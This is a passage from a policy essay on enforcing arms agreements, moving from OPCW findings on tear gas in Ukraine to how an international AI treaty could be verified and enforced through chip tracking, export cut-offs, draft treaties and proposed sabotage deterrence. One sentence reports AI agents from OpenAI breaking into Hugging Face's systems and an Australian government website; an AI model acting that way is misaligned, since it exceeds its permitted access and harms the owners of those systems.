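The evidence has improved since then. After a suspected attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024, Ukraine gave OPCW experts a grenade and soil from a trench. Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in both (OPCW, 2024). The OPCW (2025) confirmed CS at other frontline positions in February 2025 and again that June. But Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes OPCW staff as writing that their mandate on these visits was "never to look at where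 the grenades came from".

Ukraine therefore investigated the origin itself, with advice from OPCW experts. Its report on Illinka, released on 17 November 2026, was the first to connect the gas to Russian forces, according to Quell's *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (2026). The investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they said showed a drone dropping the grenade. They also traced the grenade's route to the front. A Russian state factory mass-produces the type and sends it to a military arsenal, which supplies units in the field, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

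Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative to the OPCW, replied that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a fake channel that no longer existed, and that nobody could verify its documents, according to TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev’s report on chemical incidents if warranted*. He had not yet had Russian experts assess the report. His objection matters for the video, but it does not explain how CS got into a Ukrainian trench. According to Ukraine and Britain, OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met their standards, though that does not make its conclusion the OPCW's own.

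Ukraine says that it has recorded more than 14,000 such incidents since 2022, up from the 12,500 it reported in March (Ukraine 2026), and that about 3,000 required medical treatment. These figures come from one side in the war, and the OPCW has tested samples from only a handful of places.

Russia, in turn, has told the OPCW that Ukrainian troops used munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April 2026, according to the Russian news site Vesti. Russia had already asked the organisation for a technical mission in July 2025, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Independent experts should test these claims too. But Donetsk is Ukrainian territory, much of it under Russian occupation, so inspectors invited only by Russia would face a dispute over whose consent they needed.

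On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the EU called for the OPCW to identify those responsible for using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot*. The OPCW's existing attribution team covers only Syria. Russia objects even to the OPCW's current technical assistance visits. TASS published Russia's argument that technical assistance means assessing an incident, and that interviewing witnesses and collecting videos is an investigation, which the staff have no mandate to conduct. The staff have not named anyone so far, which answers much of this objection. A new mandate from the member states would answer the rest, unless Russia is right in its older claim that the Convention gives those states no power to grant one.

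### Russia loses its seat at the OPCW

Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023, when it won 65 votes, one short of the minimum. It has lost every election since.

In the latest vote for the OPCW Executive Council, on 24 November 2026, Russia failed to win either of two Eastern European seats. It received 46 votes, down from 51 a year earlier, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Ukraine already had a seat for 2026 to 2028.

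Russia called the election a breach of the Convention, and its argument is stronger than its denials over Salisbury. Under Article VIII, each region designates its own members, and one of the five from Eastern Europe should "as a rule" be the state with the region's largest chemical industry, which is probably Russia. That wording allows exceptions, and the Conference has to choose when a region nominates more candidates than it has seats. But Russia's deputy envoy warned that any government could now demand a vote against a regional candidate it disliked, according to TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections*. Western states could one day lose seats in the same way.

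In TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*, Tarabrin also complained that allied countries would hold more than a third of the Council's seats. Any 14 members acting together can block a decision there, so a Western bloc of that size would have something like a collective veto, but it would need many other votes to impose a penalty.

Losing the seat takes little formal power from Russia, since it had only one vote there and keeps its vote in the Conference. The loss is also not a suspension of rights like Syria's, which would take a two-thirds vote of the Conference.

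The election gives a rough idea of how hard such a vote would be to win. Tarabrin said the voting rules had forced Russia's supporters to vote for its rivals too. If every ballot carried two names, 137 states voted and 46 of them, about a third, chose Russia. If those 46 all opposed an attribution mandate or a suspension and the other 91 supported it, the proposal would fall one vote short of two-thirds. But many governments abstain on such questions, which would make the proposal easier to pass, and some that backed Russia for a seat may still want to know who used the gas.

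### The accusation against American laboratories

In 2022, Russia took its charge about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine to the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention. Its evidence was mostly documents about an American programme to secure dangerous germs and improve disease monitoring in former Soviet states. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

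Russia's draft resolution would not have filled that gap. It proposed a commission of all fifteen Council members, to report within about four weeks. The commission would have consisted of diplomats rather than inspectors, and would have included both the accuser and the accused. This gave members a good reason to withhold support even if they were unsure about the laboratories, and only Russia and China voted for the draft.

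The vote could not clear the United States either, and Russia continues to repeat the charge. An independent inspectorate might have visited the laboratories and published what it found. Governments had spent more than six years negotiating one for the Biological Weapons Convention when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put its biodefence work and its companies' secrets at risk.

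## Detecting a breach of an AI agreement and withholding chips

The United States' objections to biological weapons inspections would also apply to an AI agreement, but a large AI project is easier to find than a germ laboratory. Developers train the most capable models for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a large town.

No treaty yet limits how states develop AI, so most methods of enforcing one are still proposals. Several of the researchers who proposed them want governments to pause or halt the most advanced work, but they are fairly frank about their methods' limits.

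### What an agreement could limit

The most common proposal is a ceiling on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling. These ceilings ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Any ceiling would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly.

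An agreement could also cap the number of chips in a country or the size of its data centres, which inspectors can check before anyone trains a model. It could restrict research into better algorithms too, including research that AI systems carry out.

| Limit | How a breach might show | What is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Devices that record what chips are doing; inspectors who repeat part of the declared work | Inspectors could start soon, but the devices need years of development or testing |
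| Chip stocks | A register of owners and locations, checked against factory and sales records | Simple for new chips; nobody has a full list of existing ones |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, building permits | Works today for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| AI research | Whistleblowers, interviews, reviews of computer code | Whistleblower schemes could start soon; much of the rest is a proposal |

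### Checking declared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

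Inspectors would use the sensors alongside a check of the operator's records. The operator would declare which models it trained and keep the code and data. Inspectors would repeat a sample of that work on computers both sides trust and see whether the results match. They would also compare the power readings with the power the declared work should have needed. A large gap would suggest that the chips had also done undeclared work.

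Baker and colleagues thought states could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with little preparation. They expected that cheats could evade the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still considered it an open question whether outside devices could cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

As a crude alternative, inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require this wherever inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

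All of these checks depend on knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which owners record each chip and its location, and update the entry after every sale. New chips would be fairly easy to follow because so few factories make them, but older ones would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They estimate that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

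### Breaches that leave little trace

Researchers often measure a data centre by how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would match its computing power. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

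Those figures also hold only if nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines hiding that many underwater. A submarine cable could easily supply the 150 megawatts or so that 100,000 H100s need, and seawater would cool them, but repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Teague et al. think a cheat would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

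Research leaves the least trace because some of it can be done with very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers worked out around half of the innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale.

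A secret project would also need skilled people, and one of them might report it. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of relevant researchers worldwide. He suggests offering asylum for whistleblowers' families and rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. These incentives would help less if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would know about the project.

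### A training run can finish within a month

Even if inspectors notice a breach, it may be over before anyone responds. Suppose that a state trains a model on 100,000 chips, that each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the training makes use of 40 per cent of this capacity. Together the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

Chips that together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second complete 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Twice as many chips would take half as long. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

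| Chips | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 10 days | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 300,000 | 1 day | 10 days | 96 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The assumed speed is close to that of an H100 at the numerical precision developers have commonly used for training. Newer chips are faster, so a state would need fewer of them. If the training used only 30 per cent of the chips' capacity, it would take 39 days instead of 29. The calculation assumes that the chips are close enough together, or well enough connected, to work on one model. It leaves out long stoppages and the months needed to build the data centre and run preliminary experiments. Inspectors have their best chance of detecting a breach during those months, provided they know about the site.

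Existing enforcement procedures can take longer than a prohibited training run, especially if the agreement sets a low ceiling on training compute. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably reveal, could reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Snapback of the UN sanctions on Iran took 30 days from the formal complaint. The OPCW gave Syria 90 days to correct its breaches, long enough for three such runs, and suspended its voting rights four years after the chemical attacks of 2017.

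Delay also does more damage in an AI case because a finished model is a computer file, which a government can copy and store in several places. Inspectors could still destroy Syria's hidden bombs in 2026, but no later penalty would reliably get rid of every copy of a model.

### Penalties based on suspicion

An agreement that relied on penalties would therefore need some of them to apply before anyone has proved a breach. The clearest trigger is a refused inspection. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or make it a violation in itself.

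American export law already has a rule of this kind. A regulation of November 2026 requires suppliers to ask data centres about their customers. If a data centre will not answer, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives the supplier a reason to stop selling without waiting for an investigation.

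Penalties based on suspicion will sometimes rest on a mistake, as the invasion of Iraq did in 2003. A government may also keep inspectors out because a data centre does secret military work, or because it fears inspectors will steal a model. The first penalty should therefore be easy to reverse, such as withholding chip deliveries until inspectors have seen the site. Withholding chips does not stop a training run in progress. Switching off the disputed data centre would, but the accused state would have to do it, and a state that is cheating would probably refuse.

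### The companies that make advanced chips

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors fast enough for AI work. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to track every new AI chip or to halt production.

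Neither Russia nor China could veto a decision by these companies' governments to stop supplying a violator, but each government would have to keep to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later decides to leave. The governments should also avoid making decisions by consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates exports of arms and sensitive technology, requires consensus, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that critics accuse Russia of using this rule to block updates to the control lists.

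A cut-off stops a state from adding chips and replacing broken ones, but the installed chips keep running. Meta's training run gives a rough idea of how slowly they would fail. If each of the run's 419 interruptions had destroyed one chip, Meta would have lost 2.6 per cent of its chips in 54 days, or about 17 per cent in a year. The true loss was probably much lower, because software and network faults caused some of the interruptions. Even at 17 per cent, a state that started with 100,000 chips would have about 83,000 left after a year, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in 35 days. The cut-off would hurt more over several years, as other countries installed faster chips.

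Suppliers could disable chips after installation if they sold only chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose this but acknowledge that hardware changes are not ready for use. A government that expected to be accused of a breach would also try to avoid buying such chips.

### American chip controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls do not enforce a treaty, but they are the best available test of how far a supplier can deny chips to a permanent member of the Security Council.

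Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many H100s in one place could complete 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks, but smuggled chips go to many buyers, so someone would have to gather them first. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of its chips had ended up in China (Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to customers it expected to divert them. Senators also asked him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over possible smuggling (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate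 Banking Committee*).

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. The regulation of November 2026 requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. A company renting that many would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is strict if data centres obey it. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

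American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, and the government replaced its presumption against such exports with case-by-case review. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and its competitor AMD applied to export 3.4 million chips to China and received approval for nearly 880,000. The New York Times found an empty building at one approved buyer's registered address, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

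The Chinese government then held up many of the imports. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the three months to October, but Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without saying why. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each.

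China's own production is growing from a low base. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 of them that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but those on chipmaking equipment do seem to have held Huawei back, because its Chinese manufacturer cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Domestic chips nevertheless dominated the Chinese market by August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

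Huang argues that bans cause this growth by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while sales keep China dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, replies that sales would boost China's chip industry (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). Both men have commercial interests in the question. Beijing has limited purchases of H200 chips even when Washington allowed them, which weakens Huang's argument about dependence. China's restrictions also show that a government that fears a cut-off will prepare for one, so using the threat for commercial competition now may make it less effective for enforcing a treaty later.

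China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earth exports, which many industries need. It suspended them a few weeks later under a truce in which the United States also suspended a new export rule.

The controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China, and the applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that buyers there still wanted many more than they could get. But the controls have probably not kept China from assembling enough chips for a single large training run. They also don't show whether a cut-off could make China comply with an agreement, because Washington has never said what China could do to end them. Congress is considering bills that would require chips to report their location and would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking machines, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in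 export controls*.

### How chips differ from uranium and chemicals

Chips are easier to count than uranium. A factory can give every chip a serial number, whereas inspectors have to weigh and sample nuclear material and accept some error. Advanced AI chips are also harder to make in secret, because no state can yet build a hidden factory for them. But uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, as they did at undeclared sites in Iran. A removed chip leaves no similar trace, so inspectors who arrive late would depend on records and witnesses.

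The comparison with chemical precursors is less encouraging, because chemicals such as chlorine have too many lawful users for a complete ban. Advanced AI chips also have many lawful users, but they are expensive and few companies make them, so suppliers can check each large sale. That advantage would shrink if developers learned to train dangerous models on the graphics chips in gaming computers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave those chips out of their analysis but warn that technical progress is making such training more feasible.

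Nuclear inspectors also took decades to get their present powers. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) explains that their early system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened it after discovering how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Baker therefore recommends setting up a limited inspection system for AI early, with powers that governments can expand quickly once they agree on the need.

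## Enforcement clauses for AI agreements, tested against a veto

No government is known to be negotiating an inspection system for AI. As of early December 2026, no binding agreement limited how powerful an AI system a state could develop, so inspectors would have had nothing to verify. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excludes national defence and provides no inspectors.

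The United States and China lead AI development, and either could veto a penalty if an agreement referred violations to the Security Council. Researchers have proposed several ways around this, but none has been tested.

### What governments have agreed so far

On 23 September 2026, France convened a meeting of the Security Council on AI and international security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluating and verifying advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. None of the proposals reported from the meeting included penalties.

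The permanent members disagreed about whether to have international rules. France wanted an international framework, and Britain said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said rapid progress was no reason to pause the technology or "constrain it with new global governance structures". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation but accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide on its own controls and any dialogue should proceed by consensus. A consensus rule would extend the veto from the five permanent members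 to every participant.

The next day President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel.

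Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Xi's earlier agreement with President Biden, in November 2024, was written down but narrower, saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

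Even a written promise of this kind would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

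Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Their next meeting was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He is probably right about the near term, because the United States firmly rejected international rules in September. The incident channel could still help a later agreement, because governments would need a quick way to tell an accident from a violation.

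### What the proposals do about a violation

Some proposals for an AI agreement describe inspections in detail but say little about what happens to a party that cheats. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems, with authority to inspect them and require audits. They did not say what should happen if a government refused. A body that copied the IAEA would refer such cases to the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues, who studied five security agreements for lessons about AI, list responses to confirmed violations among the subjects for future research.

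Other proposals leave the Council out or make it optional.

| Proposal | Who finds the breach | Who decides on a response | What follows | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An IAEA for AI, with referral | The agency's inspectors | Its board, then the Security Council | Whatever the Council orders | Any permanent member |
| Draft agreement by MIRI researchers (2025) | The agreement's own monitors, and members' intelligence agencies | Any member with credible evidence | Sanctions first, then sabotage or destruction of chips | Nobody formally |
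| Chips for Peace (2024) | Members, largely through their own regulators | The supplier governments | No chips for states that undercut the rules | Any major supplier that keeps selling |
| Deterrence by sabotage (2025) | Rivals' intelligence agencies | Each rival for itself | Cyberattacks, and if necessary physical attacks | Nobody formally |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, wants governments to halt work on AI that would surpass humans. Its researchers' draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Given credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, members may take "protective actions" ranging from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, they should first try measures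 such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and an appeal to the Security Council, so a veto would delay a response but not prevent one.

Members would also promise not to treat a proportionate protective action as aggression. This promise is the draft's most original answer to the veto, but its legal effect is uncertain. A state can consent to the use of force on its territory, and the African Union's founding treaty already allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But that treaty requires a collective decision, and the Union has never used the power. A government facing an attack on its data centres would probably withdraw its consent. States outside the agreement would never have consented, so the UN Charter would still protect them.

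*Chips for Peace* (2024), an essay by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, relies on trade instead. The United States and its allies would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and coordinate to prevent outsiders from undercutting the rules, mainly by controlling the supply of chips. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered nuclear technology for civilian use. O'Keefe explains the coalition's purposes more fully than its procedures, and does not specify how many members would have to agree that a state had broken the rules.

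*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an organisation that certifies whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. If a country lost its certificate, members would stop importing products that depend on its AI and could stop exporting chips to it. The organisation would decide whether a country meets the standards, and each member would apply the penalties under its own trade law, so no decision would need a Security Council vote. A member could still undermine the arrangement by failing to apply that law.

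### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) does without a treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now heads AI at Meta. They argue that if one great power tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading powers.

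A rival would begin by spying on the project. Next, it could secretly corrupt a training run or damage the chips, then attack the power supply more openly, and finally bomb the data centre. To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments tell one another which acts would provoke which responses. They also recommend building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

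Unlike penalties that work through votes or trade, sabotage can stop a training run before it finishes. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It apparently destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant without starting a war. But Iran replaced the machines and then installed many more, and American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks.

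Unlike Iran in 2010, China and the United States have nuclear weapons. An attack on either country's power grid could look like the opening of a wider war, and the victim would have little time to decide how to respond. Secrecy adds to this danger. To deter its rivals, a government has to convince them that it can reach their data centres, but if it reveals how, they will close the gap in their defences.

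The threat is also vague about what it forbids. Under nuclear deterrence, each side could recognise an attack when missiles were in the air, but a "bid for dominance" in AI looks much like ordinary commercial development until late in the project. If each side decided for itself what counted as a bid, a state could cross its rival's threshold without knowing it. An agreed ceiling on training compute would help, but the states would then need much of the inspection system that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace.

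Accidents could set off the process too. In 2026 AI agents developed by OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and into an Australian government website. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, warned that if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the breach was not a deliberate attack. A policy of mutual sabotage would make each side more likely to mistake an accident for an attack, since each would be expecting attacks.

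Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it, so clear warnings are better than none. That is a good argument for talking about limits, but a much weaker one for making sabotage the main means of enforcement, especially against a nuclear power.

### Two invented violations

A concrete case makes the weaknesses of each design easier to see. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and two states each secretly plan a run of 10²⁶, ten times the limit.

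One is a smaller state with a single data centre of 30,000 H100 chips. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, its run would take about 96 days. Inspectors notice that the site is using more power than the declared work needs, and the government refuses to let them in. The government says the site does secret military work, and its patron on the Council accepts that explanation.

The other is a permanent member with a million such chips, enough to finish the run in about three days. Inspectors learn of it a month later from a whistleblower.

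Four designs could apply to these violations.

Under a referral-only clause, inspectors report to a governing board, the board sends the case to the Security Council, and only the Council can impose a penalty.

Under a finding-and-suspension clause, the members decide by a two-thirds vote that a state has broken the agreement. They can then take away its voting rights, its offices and its share of any benefits the agreement provides, much as the OPCW did with Syria.

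The automatic cut-off works like snapback but applies to chip exports. Supplier governments pass laws in advance under which export licences lapse if a state keeps inspectors out for seven days, or if the board finds it in breach. Deliveries resume only when a majority of the agreement's members votes to lift the cut-off. This avoids a defect of the Iranian version, which allowed a single permanent member to keep the penalty in force indefinitely.

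Under matched commitments, the United States and China accept the same limits, and if one breaks them, the other no longer has to observe them.

The outcomes in the table are reasoning from these assumptions, not evidence.

| Design | Smaller state with a patron | Permanent member |
|---|---|---|
| Referral only | Board reports it; patron vetoes any penalty | Violator vetoes any penalty on itself |
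| Finding and suspension | Suspended if two-thirds agree; loses votes and benefits | Suspension harder to win and easier to ignore; violator may leave |
| Automatic chip cut-off | New deliveries stop within days, unless the patron makes or resells chips | Depends on the member: strong against Britain or France, weak against China, probably unworkable against the United States |
| Matched commitments that lapse together | No direct effect | Rival may train a model of the same size, but starts a month late |

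None of the four designs would stop either training run, because the smaller state would already have its 30,000 chips and the permanent member would finish before anyone knew. The designs can work only by deterrence, and they differ in how likely they make a response and how much it would hurt the violator.

### Why the chip cut-off depends on the violator

The automatic cut-off works best against the smaller state. If the government had planned to double its stock of 30,000 chips every year, it would have had 120,000 after two years. Under the cut-off it would still have at most 30,000, a quarter of what it planned, while its neighbours bought newer and faster chips. The patron could not prevent this with a veto in the Security Council.

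The patron could still get around the cut-off without a veto by supplying the chips itself. Russia makes no comparable chips, so its protection would help little. China could send chips made by Huawei, though Chinese companies want more chips than the country can produce. If the patron were the United States, the cut-off would probably fail, because the American government would have to stop its own companies from selling to a state it was defending.

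The results vary even more against a permanent member. Britain and France buy almost all their advanced AI chips abroad, so a cut-off would hurt them. They are also the permanent members that spoke most clearly in favour of international rules. Western governments have restricted advanced chip sales to Russia since 2022, which leaves them little more to withhold.

China has faced American chip controls for just as long, and Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy under licence. The same week, Trump said he would accept selling China no chips at all, KJZZ reported. A state is not deterred by a penalty it expects to suffer anyway, so the United States would have to restore some of the trade and make it conditional on compliance before the threat of a cut-off could deter China.

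Punishing the United States would require Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to stop supplying it, and it is hard to imagine their governments agreeing. All three rely on the United States for their defence, and American companies design most of the chips and provide essential parts of the manufacturing equipment.

That leaves matched commitments as the most credible response to a violation by either of the two leading AI powers, since the injured side would not need a third country's help. But matched commitments do not address violations by the smaller state. An agreement could partly close this gap by counting chips that a great power's companies own abroad towards that power's own limit. If a great power let its companies build data centres for a smaller state, the smaller state's violations would use up part of the great power's allowance. The rule would not cover chips that the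 smaller state had bought outright.

### Would the major powers sign?

A government that agrees to automatic penalties gives up its chance to argue later that its case is different. Iran accepted snapback because it was already under sanctions. The United States and China are not in that position, and the leading country has the least reason to accept limits. In September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

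Treaty bodies have often attracted members by offering them benefits. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. That approach could bring in countries without an AI industry. The United States and China already have the technology, so an agreement could instead offer each of them the other's restraint.

The choice of penalty therefore depends on what they would accept from each other. Each side might object less to a suspension of its rival's obligations, which the rival would demand anyway, than to a penalty administered by an international body. They could reserve automatic cut-offs for smaller states, but those states could reasonably complain that the strongest members had written a rule for everybody else. The NPT, which sets separate duties for nuclear and non-nuclear powers, has faced that complaint for half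 a century.

Negotiators could also begin with a narrow obligation and attach a firm penalty to it. Amodei's example, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, would suit this approach politically because no government admits to wanting such weapons. But it would be harder to verify than a limit on training, since a state could misuse a model it was entitled to have. An early automatic penalty would work better for a duty to admit inspectors to large data centres, because everyone can see whether a state has let them in.

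### False alarms

A penalty that starts automatically will sometimes hit a state that has done nothing wrong. When violations are rare, the share of penalties that fall on compliant states is higher than the accuracy of the inspections suggests.

Suppose that inspectors carry out 200 checks a year on states that are complying, and that each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly indicating a breach. They will raise two false alarms a year. Suppose also that a real breach occurs once every five years and that inspectors detect 90 per cent of them, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 true alarms a year. The share of alarms that are real is then

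0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 2) ≈ 8 per cent.

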